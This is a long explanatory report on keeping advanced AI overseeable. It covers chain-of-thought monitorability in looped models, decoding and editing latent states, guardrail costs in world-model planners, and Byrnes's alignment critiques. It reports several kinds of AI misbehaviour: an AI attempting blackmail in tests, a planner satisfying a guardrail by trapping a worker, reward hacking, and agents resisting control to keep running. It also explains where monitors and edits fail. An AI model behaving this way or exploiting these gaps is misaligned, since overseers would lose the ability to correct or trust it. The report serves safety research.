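In 2025 Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability, but left them to decide what to do about it. Later proposals are more specific. Redwood wants companies to track and publish NLS depth. The most important figure is the maximum depth they use in practice. The greatest depth at which the model would readily perform well is also useful, because it would show whether depth can be adjusted. Redwood also asks companies to disclose when they train a shallow model on the outputs of a deep one, because the shallow model could inherit some of the deep one's dangers.

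A fixed limit would be simple to state. A ceiling of 17,000, the current maximum for open models, would allow 32 layers to loop six times but not seven, given the vector length and context used in the table above. Such a limit would stop designs that carry a hidden state through thousands of tokens, where the difference in depth is very large. It would be less useful for deciding between two and four loops, and it would not address reasoning that leaves the text because of better pretraining.

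Other proposals measure the result instead of the design. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends that developers create and publish standard monitorability tests. draganover asks every leading laboratory to publish, as OpenAI has done, how its models' capability without a chain of thought varies with perplexity. This data would help outsiders see when a new architecture departs from the trend.

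*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* calls for outside access to chains of thought and for four published indicators. Two cover how naturally the text reads and how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning. The other two measure how often a monitor detects misbehaviour and how much it gains from reading the chain of thought. The last is especially relevant to a looped model, because if a monitor catches as much misbehaviour without the text as with it, the text no longer contributes to oversight, even if it is readable. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them publishes all four indicators.

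O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI systems must not be made more capable in ways that make them harder for people to scrutinise, and *Astra is hard to monitor* favours binding rules if voluntary restraint fails. A company that publishes its model's depth can still lose customers to a rival whose model runs more loops, a problem that rules would address but disclosure does not.

Training may be able to recover some monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. The stage doesn't use a monitor, which avoids teaching the model to satisfy one. Monitorability improved in all three models tested, whose chains of thought had become less monitorable in different ways. The training strengthens a model's habit of writing out its reasoning but doesn't change the model's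 depth, so a model with many loops could still reason without writing.

An organisation that is considering a recurrent component can ask its supplier for most of this information before signing a contract:

- the largest number of layer applications between readable tokens, at the highest setting that still improves results;
- whether any unreadable state lasts beyond one token or one conversation;
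- the model's performance without a chain of thought, compared with an ordinary model of equal perplexity;
- how much misbehaviour monitors catch from reasoning alone, from actions alone and from both.

The contract can then fix the number of loops and require the supplier to repeat the tests before changing that number. If the supplier won't give the first figure, the buyer should assume the number of loops can be increased.

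## Reading the internal states instead

If loops move reasoning out of the text, people may still be able to recover it from the vectors inside the model. The basic test is to decode the state after each loop into words, then change that state and check whether the answer changes as the decoded words would suggest. Decoding alone shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Changing the state alone can also mislead, because almost any large disturbance changes a model's answers.

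Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, give an example of the second problem. They added random noise to Ouro 1.4B's starting state, with the noise twice as large as the state. The share of safety prompts that the model refused fell from 73% to 25%, but the model followed the harmful request in only 12 of the 73 answers that flipped. In 24 it answered a harmless misreading of the request, and in 25 it began reasoning without reaching an answer. The drop in refusals therefore does not show that the noise hit a mechanism for refusing. An edit is good evidence only when it produces the specific answer that the decoded words predict.

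Looped models suit this test better than ordinary transformers in one respect. Every loop ends at the same point in the network, so the model's own output layers can turn each loop's result into words. An ordinary transformer's output layer never receives a middle layer's state during training, so reading that state requires an approximation such as the Jacobian lens.

### A task with known steps

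In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a task in which every intermediate step has one correct value. The prompt lists, in shuffled order, the links between 16 numbered points that form a ring, then gives a starting point and a number of hops. If the links lead from 3 to 11, then to 6, 2 and 9, the answer after four hops from 3 is 9. The training never singled out the intermediate points.

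Their main model ran four layers eight times. Linear probes found the intermediate points appearing in order, roughly one per loop. The model's own output layers showed a similar pattern in one trained copy. When the researchers stopped that copy after the fourth loop, it gave the fourth point a probability of 0.53, and when they stopped it after the seventh, it gave the seventh point a probability of 1.00. An ordinary 32-layer model that had learned the same task was much harder to follow. On four-hop problems, the probes found no point beyond the start in its first 25 layers, then all four within the next five.

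The number of hops a model makes per loop depends on how many loops it runs. A model that ran eight layers four times made several hops inside a single loop, so someone who read only its internal state at the end of each loop would miss steps.

Sesodia and colleagues then copied the state from one run into another with the same ring but a different starting point. In their illustration, a model walking from 3 receives the state of a walk from 0, finishes the walk from 0 and writes 7 instead of 9. In two of three trained copies, this worked every time from the second loop onward. In the third, it worked every time only from the sixth loop onward, when the copied state may already have contained the answer.

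The swap shows that the state determines the answer, but the copied state might hold only the new starting point. A stricter version of the test used a second prompt with the same start and different links. If the state holds the current point, the model should continue from there along its own links. Only one of five trained copies did so, and none of the copies that ran two layers 16 times did. There is therefore good evidence that these models pass through readable steps, but only weak evidence that they compute the answer from them.

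*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) found a clearer causal pattern in a related design, which feeds its final state back in as the next input instead of looping its layers. Small models had to decide which of two candidates a chain of statements leads to. One version could reread the prompt when answering, and the other had to answer from six hidden states alone. The researchers swapped two links at a chosen depth in the chain, which made the other candidate correct, then copied single hidden states from the altered run into the original run. In the restricted version, swaps near the start of the chain took effect through early states, and deeper swaps took effect only through later ones, as expected if the model searches step by step. The pattern was less clear in the version that could reread the prompt.

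This resembles the argument from necessity for written reasoning, since a state is easier to interpret when the answer has to pass through it. The restriction did not hurt performance on this task. The restricted version did slightly better than the other on chains longer than those in training, and eight of its 20 components reproduced 91% of its choices on those longer chains. However, these models have only four layers and were trained only on this task.

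### Conflicting readings of Huginn

Results from models trained on ordinary text are less clear. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden steps in Huginn by giving it short sums and requiring an immediate answer. Huginn got only 19% right, so they focused on 67 correct answers whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model working step by step should rank 6 highly before 7. Instead, the intermediate and final results both rose quickly in the rankings over the first few loops, with the final result generally ahead. In most examples the order reversed at around the sixth loop, and Lu and colleagues don't explain why.

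The result also depended on the decoding method. Direct decoding of the state after Huginn's fourth core layer gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while passing the same state through Huginn's exit layers before decoding it gave digits. For the state after the first core layer, however, direct decoding worked better.

Cui and Ye (2026) used the exit layers after each of 30 loops and found what looks like deliberation in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*. They gave Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions. Asked how starfish are classified, it first favoured "fish" and later switched to "echinoderm". It switched like this in 32% of cases. The option it abandoned was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, compared with a third for a random choice among the three wrong answers. Only 52% of the switches ended on the right answer.

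Cui and Ye also made the questions easier by replacing the wrong options with implausible ones. The original questions took 54% more loops than the easier ones before the predictions stopped changing much. The easier ones therefore took about 35% fewer loops, not the 54% fewer reported in the abstract. The experiment changed the questions without directly changing the internal states, so it doesn't show that an early preference affected the final answer.

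The two findings are compatible, because a model can revise its guess among four listed options without computing one result and then using it to compute another. Sesodia and colleagues suggest two further reasons why Lu and colleagues found so little. The first is that Lu and colleagues trained no probes, and in the ring task probes found steps that direct decoding missed. The second is that Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops, whereas each ring model always ran the same number of loops and could fit its steps to that number.

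A simpler possibility is that Huginn does little hidden multi-step reasoning. On school maths problems without written reasoning, its accuracy rose only from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32. With written reasoning it reached at least 24.9%.

Ouro gives better examples of hidden steps. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, asked Ouro 2.6B about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In the first loop the lens showed words such as "boots" and "footwear". In the second it showed "Italy", which was not in the prompt. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared by the end of the second loop, but the answer settled only in the fourth. These few hand-picked prompts don't show how often an auditor would find such a step without knowing what to look for.

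### Settling down, repeating stages and deciding early

Other studies describe the loops in ways that seem incompatible with a chain of steps. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* compares four models on school maths problems, using the state after 128 loops as an approximate end point. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to loop approached that state quickly, while Ouro 1.4B kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer had its own resting state, so every further loop repeated the same sequence of states.

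The layers inside a loop also tended to repeat the stages of an ordinary transformer. They mixed information between tokens much as a comparable ordinary model does, the middle layers represented meaning best, and later layers refined the prediction of the next word. The exception was Huginn, whose mixing pattern matched no known ordinary model.

Olszowiec and colleagues applied a looser criterion to eight models. They counted a token's state as settled if its last changes were less than a quarter as large as its first, and they also recorded when the top-ranked word stopped changing.

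| Model | Tokens whose state settles | Answer tokens with their final top word after one loop |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 10–19% | 76–89% |
| Ouro 2.6B | 93–96% | 76–89% |
| Parcae and Rec-OLMo | 98–100% | 76–89% |
| LoopUS | Nearly all | 33%, then 96% after two loops |
| Huginn | 98–100% | 33%, then 90% after 8 to 11 loops |

Rec-OLMo and LoopUS are ordinary models that other researchers converted to loop. The 76–89% range covers all the models listed beside it. In both studies, the small Ouro drifts. The larger Ouro mostly settles, at least over the six loops tested, so drifting is not a fixed property of the design.

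None of this rules out hidden steps. A state can pass through several intermediate results before it settles, and the same layers can do the same kind of work on different content in each loop. Seeing the final word early also doesn't show that later loops do nothing, because most words in an answer are easy to predict from the words before them. The average number of times the top word changed differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest maths problems, yet Wang and Reid's examples include single answers that took two to four loops to form. A monitor should therefore focus on the tokens whose readings change between loops.

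Settling matters more when an operator adds loops after release. *A Mechanistic Analysis* describes small models in which a single number set how much of the old state carried over to the next loop. The models were trained with at most 16 loops and then run for up to 128. The layers kept their stages when the number was 0.25, but at 1.0 the stages drifted and predictions became worse. If a model does not settle, a reading tool checked at one loop count may stop working at a higher one.

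### Why edits fade

Wang and Reid tested whether edits to the state have the predicted effect. In 192 trials, they swapped one concept for another in the middle of a computation and counted how often the answer changed to match. On an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-27B, this worked 42% of the time. On Ouro, it worked 38% of the time when they repeated the edit in the second, third and fourth loops, but only 21% when they made it in the second loop alone. In the failed single-loop trials, the new answer typically rose to seventh place after the second loop, then fell to 44th by the end as the later loops rebuilt the original answer from the rest of the prompt and returned it to first place.

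Deleting a concept gave the same result. Removing one direction for the concept in Ouro's second loop changed none of 42 correct answers. Removing ten directions left only six of those answers correct, while removing ten random directions did little harm. An overseer who deletes a dangerous concept once and sees no change might conclude that the model wasn't using it, when a later loop had restored it.

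Edits to Huginn's state worked only within about two loops of the point for which the researchers had fitted the lens. The state keeps very little by itself and depends on the prompt, which the model feeds into every loop. When Wang and Reid substituted a slightly different prompt, the answer changed to fit it in all 30 tests, even when only the last four of 16 loops received the new prompt. Changing the input controls a model of this kind more reliably than editing its state.

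### Do shared weights help?

A looped model has fewer distinct parts to study than an ordinary model of the same depth. Wang and Reid found that lenses fitted separately to two of Huginn's loops were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.9991, where 1 is a perfect match. Olszowiec and colleagues checked whether attention heads change roles from loop to loop, since an auditor would then have to study each head again for every loop. On a scale from 0 for a fixed role to 1 for no stable role, the models scored between 0.02 and 0.44. About half of this change was common to all heads.

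The advantage depends on which model the looped model is compared with. A looped model has no fewer parts than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, and its extra loops add computation to follow. Finding that a hidden state can be decoded also doesn't reduce opaque serial depth as Sheffield and colleagues define it.

Learning how the parts work is also different from following what they compute in a particular case. A monitor that lists the top five words after each of four loops would produce 20,000 words for a 1,000-token answer. Like the lens readings of ordinary models, these words wouldn't show how the concepts relate.

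The most serious gap concerns plans that a model isn't yet acting on. Wang and Reid point out that the Jacobian lens measures how a state affects upcoming output, so it can't distinguish absent content from content that is present but idle. When they asked the three models to bring an unmentioned concept to mind, the lens showed nothing in any of them, which doesn't establish whether the concept was there. The lens could miss an intention to misbehave later for the same reason.

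Internal readings can therefore add to a monitor's evidence, but they can't yet replace lost text. A buyer can reasonably ask for a looped model whose output layers can decode its internal states after every loop. The supplier should also show that edits to those states have the predicted effect at the loop count the buyer will use.

### Predictions that people can look at

World models pose the same problem with images. DreamerV3's decoder can turn an imagined state into an image, so a person can watch a rollout and notice if, for example, a tree vanishes halfway through. A model that predicts only representations has no such decoder, so researchers have to train one to view its predictions. V-JEPA 2 did this for its robot model.

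An added decoder doesn't affect the plan. The detail in a sharp image may come from what the decoder learned about kitchens, and a blurred image may result from a weak decoder rather than a vague prediction. DreamerV3's images are more closely tied to its states because it learned the two together. But its actor chooses actions from the state, not the image, and the image doesn't show the predicted reward.

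The decode-and-edit test applies here too. An experimenter could change the latent state until the decoded picture shows the cup 10 centimetres further left, then check whether the planned movement shifts with it. If the plan stays the same, the picture is a poor guide to what the planner uses. V-JEPA 2's planner also computes a predicted distance from the goal for each candidate action, which can be read without a decoder. These distances show which outcome the planner ranks highest, but not what else the action would do. AXIOM's separate objects and rules of motion are even easier to inspect.

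### Whether labels predict behaviour

Some designers argue that a brain-like structure makes a model interpretable from the start. Pathway's Dragon Hatchling (2025), the predecessor of BDH-CQ, represents text with many neuron-like units, only a small share of which are active at once. Its memory consists of connections that strengthen when the units at both ends are active. Pathway reported that some individual connections strengthen when the text mentions a particular kind of thing, such as a currency.

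That evidence comes from decoding alone. If "currency connection" is a good label, weakening the connection should harm answers about currencies but not answers about countries, and strengthening it should make the model bring up currencies. It would also help to know what share of the model's connections have a clear label, since a few good examples are weak evidence about the rest.

The advantage might also come from sparsity rather than any resemblance to neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests transformers with most of their weights set to zero. After the researchers removed the parts of each model not needed for a simple task, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with similar prediction error. At a fixed model size, having fewer non-zero weights made the model easier to read but less capable. Making the model larger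 while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both readability and capability. A fair baseline for Dragon Hatchling would therefore be an equally sparse transformer.

The Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, a 2025 design from the Swiss university EPFL, labels whole modules. Each layer contains four specialist modules, for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, which correspond to brain networks that neuroscientists have identified. The researchers first trained the specialists on examples sorted by type, then trained the whole model together. They reported that removing a specialist harmed performance in the matching area, and that favouring one over another could steer the model's answers.

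Removing a module and measuring the damage gives better evidence of its function than its label alone, provided the damage is specific, as it should be for any function borrowed from the brain. Removing the logic module should lower maths scores much more than scores on questions about people's feelings, and removing the social module should do the opposite. Comparison with an equally large model with unlabelled specialists would show whether sorting the examples made the difference. The separate planning module in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model contributed little, so a module's name is not a reliable guide to what it does.

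Even a label that passes these tests describes a module's subject area rather than the model's intention. A model could use its logic, social and language modules together to plan how to deceive a user, and each module's label would still be accurate.

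## Keeping control over goals and behaviour

People would not need to read every plan a system makes if they could decide in advance which plans it may carry out. LeCun claims this advantage for agents that plan with a world model. In his account, an agent built on a language model maps each situation straight to an action and cannot predict the result. The agents he proposes search for the actions that minimise a cost function, and engineers can add safety terms, called guardrails, to that function. *Real World. Real Intelligence*, from his company AMI Labs, describes systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails".

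### Guardrail costs

LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, puts a task cost on the final predicted state and guardrail costs on the states along the way. One way to write this is that the planner chooses the actions a that minimise

F(s_T) + w Σ_t G(s_t), where s_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t)

P is the world model, s a predicted state, F the task cost, G the guardrail cost and w the guardrail's weight. In earlier slides, LeCun (2023) equates the method with model predictive control, which engineers have long used to steer machines by repeatedly planning a short way ahead.

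Suppose a warehouse robot has to fetch a box. F is the length of the trip in seconds, and G measures how far the robot intrudes into a one-metre zone around any person.

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total if w = 2 | Total if w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive past a worker at 20 cm | 4 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 8 |
| Take the next aisle | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Shut a fire door on the worker, then drive through | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

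Without a guardrail, the robot drives past the worker because that is quickest. With a guardrail weight of 2, it still does, because the guardrail adds a penalty to that plan but doesn't rule it out. With a weight of 5, the detour scores better than driving past, but shutting the fire door scores better than both. Shutting the door satisfies the guardrail completely but traps the worker, because the designers penalised closeness when they meant to penalise harm.

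A rule that rejects every plan with a guardrail cost above zero would remove the need to choose a weight, but it would still allow the fire door. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes several kinds of limit. Suppose an accident has a cost of 50 and a plan has a 1% chance of causing one. The plan's expected cost is 0.5, so a limit of 1 on expected cost would allow it. A limit of 0.1% on the chance of an accident would reject it, but only if the world model's probabilities are accurate.

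No limit protects against a danger that the latent state leaves out. If the encoder misses a worker crouching behind a shelf, driving past has a guardrail cost of 0 and a total cost of 4, whatever the guardrail's weight. LeCun wants world models to ignore irrelevant details, but an encoder may learn to drop a detail before anyone realises it matters for safety. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines a guardrail's safe set in terms of the agent's own latent states, so that guardrail cannot distinguish two situations that produce the same state. Planners also tend to find plans whose guardrail cost the world model underestimates, just as they find plans whose rewards are overestimated.

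### Penalties and hard limits in a parking test

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) compared a penalty with a hard limit in simulated parking. The study used LeWorldModel, the small world model described earlier, and froze it after training. An episode counted as unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area or, if it was a truck with a trailer, jackknifed.

For the penalty, a small added network predicted the vehicle's clearance from the latent states, and the planner heavily penalised any plan with a negative clearance. The hard limit, or shield, works in four steps:

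1. One added network converts the predicted latent states into positions and angles, and another marks unsafe areas in the current camera image.
2. The researchers compare predicted and real motion on 1,000 recorded drives that they kept out of training. They take the largest scaled error from each drive and use the 951st smallest of these as a safety margin.
3. The planner checks every position within that margin against the unsafe areas.
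4. It keeps only as much of a plan as leaves the vehicle able to stop safely, and otherwise falls back on an earlier plan that it has already checked.

With the penalty, 36.5% of car episodes, 41.7% of truck episodes and 12.5% of episodes in a photorealistic car park were unsafe, compared with none of the 288 episodes with the shield. The two systems also predicted motion differently, so an ablation is better evidence of the shield's effect. When Kim and colleagues removed only the shield, 34.4% of truck episodes became unsafe and the share of successful parkings fell from 82.3% to 60.4%. Some episodes also became unsafe when they kept the shield but removed the safety margin.

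Zero in 288 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. The mathematical guarantee is weaker, at 95% for a plan carried out without replanning. It covers only errors in predicted motion, and assumes that obstacles stay still and that the image network detects all of them. The shield's task was also easy in one respect, because designers can define a collision or a jackknifed trailer exactly and a simulator can label every example. LeCun's claim is therefore best supported where people can translate the latent state into physical quantities and define the danger in those terms.

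Such quantities are rarely available for agents that work with text and software. *DreamGuard* (2026) gives language-model agents a recurrent world model that estimates, before each action, the immediate hazard and the risk of the sequence of actions so far. But *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) finds that relying more on a world model's predictions does not steadily improve safety. Using predictions to constrain actions gave useful protection in some cases, but the benefit varied between models and environments. These constraints could also reduce the number of tasks completed, and they made the agents much more expensive to run.

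### What belongs in the cost

Guardrails restrict an agent that already has goals, but in a 2022 paper LeCun also proposed where those goals would come from. A fixed module called the intrinsic cost, which he compares to the amygdala, would measure the agent's discomfort. It could include pain, hunger and curiosity, as well as social drives such as pleasure at the joy of nearby people. Neither training nor outsiders could alter the module, a restriction intended to prevent a gradual drift towards bad behaviour.

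Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that this list could produce an agent that resists control. He starts with hunger. If hunger means a low battery, and people might decide not to recharge the agent, then it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Removing hunger would not be enough, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running and gain resources.

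The social drives raise a different problem, since somebody has to turn "joy in nearby humans" into code. In one approach that Byrnes sketches, people label video frames for joy, praise and pain, and engineers train a network on the labels, freeze it and use its score as part of the cost. But the network might give a very good score to a scene of people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, thanking the machine. It would have to judge scenes unlike any that people had labelled, and the agent would be searching for exactly the scenes that the network overrates. The critic, which learns to estimate future cost, would have the same difficulty with unfamiliar plans.

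One reader objected that LeCun's cost module would take the world model's latent state as input, not raw video. Byrnes accepts that this might ease the problem of unfamiliar scenes. But people would then have to label states they can't interpret, and the meaning of those states would shift as the world model kept learning while the cost stayed fixed. A designer who combines a fixed cost with a memory that learns in use should expect this mismatch.

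LeCun has publicly answered such worries by comparing AI with turbojets, which nobody could have made safe before they were invented. In the design on his slides, when a plan turns out differently from the prediction, learning adjusts only the world model or the critic. This corrects mistaken forecasts but not a badly written cost. In reply to the general argument for trial and error, Byrnes says it is a poor way to develop a new intelligent species, because researchers might learn how to build a capable agent before they learn how to make it care about people. They disagree mainly about whether early failures would be small enough to learn from.

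### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes bases his criticism on a wider account of the brain. In this account, the brain's learning part, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns to model the world and make plans. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives that make some outcomes good, such as eating when hungry, and others bad, such as pain. An AI with the same division would learn its world model and its critic, but programmers would write the reward function that steers it.

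In such a system, knowledge alone doesn't create goals. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of watching a man queue for ice cream. An observer without social drives learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but will want to queue only if it already likes ice cream. Learning that the man wants ice cream doesn't make the observer want it too, just as hunters can work out what their prey wants without wanting it themselves.

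Byrnes thinks language models differ from brain-like AI because their first stage of training turns what people write directly into what the model does. He attributes about 99% of their skilled behaviour to this imitation. In his invented example, a model's chance of writing a correct proof rises from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1% through imitation, then to 30% through later training. Measured in factors of ten, imitation accounts for 47 of the 49.5, or 95% of the increase. Models also learn much of people's ordinary decency from the text. Byrnes expects this protection to weaken as developers train models harder on getting results, and he expects brain-like AI never to have it.

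Models with the loops or added memories described earlier still learn mainly by predicting human text, so neither feature by itself changes where a model's goals come from. Training an agent from scratch on reward does change the source of its goals. Such an agent can follow its reward function literally, as one game-playing program did when it paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

*The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment failure. Outer alignment fails when the reward doesn't match what the designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its camera. Inner alignment fails when the plans the robot finds appealing are not those the reward favours. This happens if the reward is right but the robot has learned to value the sound of the vacuum cleaner. Byrnes says that nobody, including him, knows how to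 solve the problem.

Byrnes is now looking for a solution in human social drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he calls the reward function "by far our most important intervention point" and considers two candidates for it. Sympathy Reward would make an AI want its friends to feel good, but on its own it might lead a powerful AI to sedate everyone into bliss. Approval Reward would make the AI want its friends to think well of it, which could add honesty and respect for what people want.

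Byrnes doubts that copying these drives would be enough. The AI might sympathize with teddy bears, or fail to sympathize with people. The desire for approval might also keep people honest only because others of similar power could catch them. If so, it would fail in an AI that nobody could catch. But he also notes that some people care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character. He has gone back and forth between these arguments, and no experiment has settled the question.

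### Little compute and little warning

How much time people would have to solve this depends on how such an AI arrives. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that the cortex runs one fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet worked out. His evidence is that the design fits in a small genome and that the same brain, without modification, learned farming, science and rocketry. He makes these guesses about an AI that used the method:

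- It would need a thousandth of the training compute of language models in 2022, and perhaps only a gaming graphics card to run.
- Once it did anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and no more than about two years.
- The method itself is probably 5 to 25 years away.

A training run using a thousandth of GPT-4's compute would take about 2 × 10²² operations. Ten Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could finish it in about 23 days at full speed. Governments that watch only the largest data centres would miss it, and limits on model depth would be equally hard to enforce. Developers would also have little time to test any control method on a weaker version.

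A long reply posted under the essay disputes Byrnes's view that the transition would be fast. It argues that early versions of the method would be inefficient, so they would appear first on large clusters, possibly combined with language models, and would already be useful there. It adds that language models took years to develop, even though their simple core would fit in a 30-page guide. Byrnes argues that a slow transition would need some bottleneck and that he can't see one. The reply suggests that the bottleneck could be getting from an algorithm that needs 1,000 times the brain's computation to one that matches the brain.

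Byrnes and the reply both cite game-playing programs. Byrnes says AlphaZero needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman play, while the reply estimates that this step took 30 to 300 times more compute. A similar increase would hardly delay a group that started with ten chips, because a company could obtain 3,000, but it would stop a group that was already using the largest data centre. The disagreement therefore depends on how efficient the first working version is, which nobody can measure yet.

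Byrnes also assumes that language models will remain a research aid, like a search engine. If he is wrong, they may reach superintelligence first, or find the brain's method themselves. Neither outcome would solve the problem of writing a safe reward function for an agent that doesn't learn by imitation.

### Copying more of the brain

Designers may copy how the brain learns but leave out what makes people safe. One response is to copy more of the brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews seven ways to do this, from training AI on brain recordings to simulating whole brains. The hope is that AI would then cope with unfamiliar situations and cooperate as people can.

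Their clearest example is the adversarial image, a picture with small changes designed to make a network misclassify it. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, Patrick Mineault shows a photograph of his chihuahua that a network labels a microwave after someone adds noise invisible to people. More data and computing power have not removed this weakness.

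Brain data has helped in image recognition. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues replaced the first stage of a standard network, ResNet-50, with a simulation of the primary visual cortex based on recordings from primates. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Adversarial training, the conventional defence against images altered to fool a network, trains the network on such images.

| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images | Adversarial images |
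|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| With simulated visual cortex | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 |
| With adversarial training | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 |

The simulated cortex tripled accuracy on adversarial images and reduced accuracy on clean ones much less than adversarial training did. It barely improved accuracy on images with ordinary corruption such as blur. Its cells respond with random noise, as real neurons do. Noise can make any network harder to attack, so some of the gain may have little to do with the brain's wiring.

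The brain may not be as robust as this approach assumes. In 2022 Chong Guo and colleagues altered images to disrupt individual neurons in monkeys' visual systems, and found the neurons about as easy to disrupt as units in adversarially trained networks. People may still resist such images by combining signals from many neurons or by looking again, but copying single-neuron responses might not give a network that ability. Both studies concern vision, and neither tests whether a language agent resists manipulation.

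The argument that brain-inspired AI would be cooperative has less support. Mineault points to people's ability to infer what others mean and want, which could help an AI follow ambiguous instructions. Byrnes's example of the hunter is a direct objection, since an agent can understand people's wishes perfectly without caring about them. An AI would also need the motive to act on those wishes, and Mineault notes that neuroscience has yet to explain how the brain balances competing rewards.

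Mineault and colleagues raise several of these doubts themselves, calling many of the proposals embryonic and warning that some ways of copying the brain could increase risk. People wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, so a faithful copy would do the same. Even identical twins can lead very different lives, so copying a trustworthy person would not guarantee a trustworthy machine. Mineault and colleagues recommend copying selected abilities and favour methods that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) draws the harsher conclusion that people should expect no more from generally intelligent agents than from well-behaved humans and trained animals.

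### Comparing the levers

Each design gives people a different lever, and few of these levers have had a serious test on a capable system.

| Lever | What it changes | Most relevant test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail cost or shield | Which plans the agent accepts | Small world model, simulated parking | Misses dangers that the state or the cost leaves out |
| Reward | What the agent learns to pursue | Leading language models, after imitation | Loopholes, and a change requires more training |
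| Internal state | The content of one computation | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Later processing can undo an edit |
| Cap on loops | How much the model computes per token | Ouro, for accuracy only | Does not affect the model's aims |
| Snapshot | What the system has learned in use | None for the learning memories described earlier | Cannot undo actions |

Of the control methods covered here, only rewards and state edits have been tested on leading models. Developers routinely use rewards to shape a language model's behaviour, but they start from a model that already imitates people, so their success is weak evidence about an agent that learns from reward alone. State edits have worked in experiments but are not routinely used for control. They can also backfire. Claude attempted blackmail in some runs, but only after researchers had removed its internal signs that it was being tested.

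The controls also differ in how quickly they take effect. A change to a guardrail cost affects the next plan, with no retraining. A new reward takes effect gradually, because the critic has to unlearn its old estimates. A cap on loops works immediately and can have little effect on accuracy, as it did for Ouro on MMLU, but it would not stop a harmful plan that needs few steps. Restoring a snapshot is also quick, once someone has noticed a problem.

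Byrnes sees a practical advantage in brain-like designs because engineers know which part of the system is the world model and which is the critic, so they know where to intervene even if they can't interpret either. A reader of his essay replied that the world model can also learn values and the critic can also learn to plan, so the labels may mislead. As with any named module, engineers would have to test the labels by changing one part and checking that only the expected behaviour changes.

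Before relying on any lever, a buyer can ask the supplier for a similar check. The supplier picks a harmless action, such as opening a particular folder, and gives the agent tasks that it can finish fastest by taking that action. The supplier then applies the lever and counts how often the agent still opens the folder, how often it reaches the same contents by another route, and how many ordinary tasks it now fails. Repeating the test after an update, or with more loops, would show whether the lever still works on the system in use.
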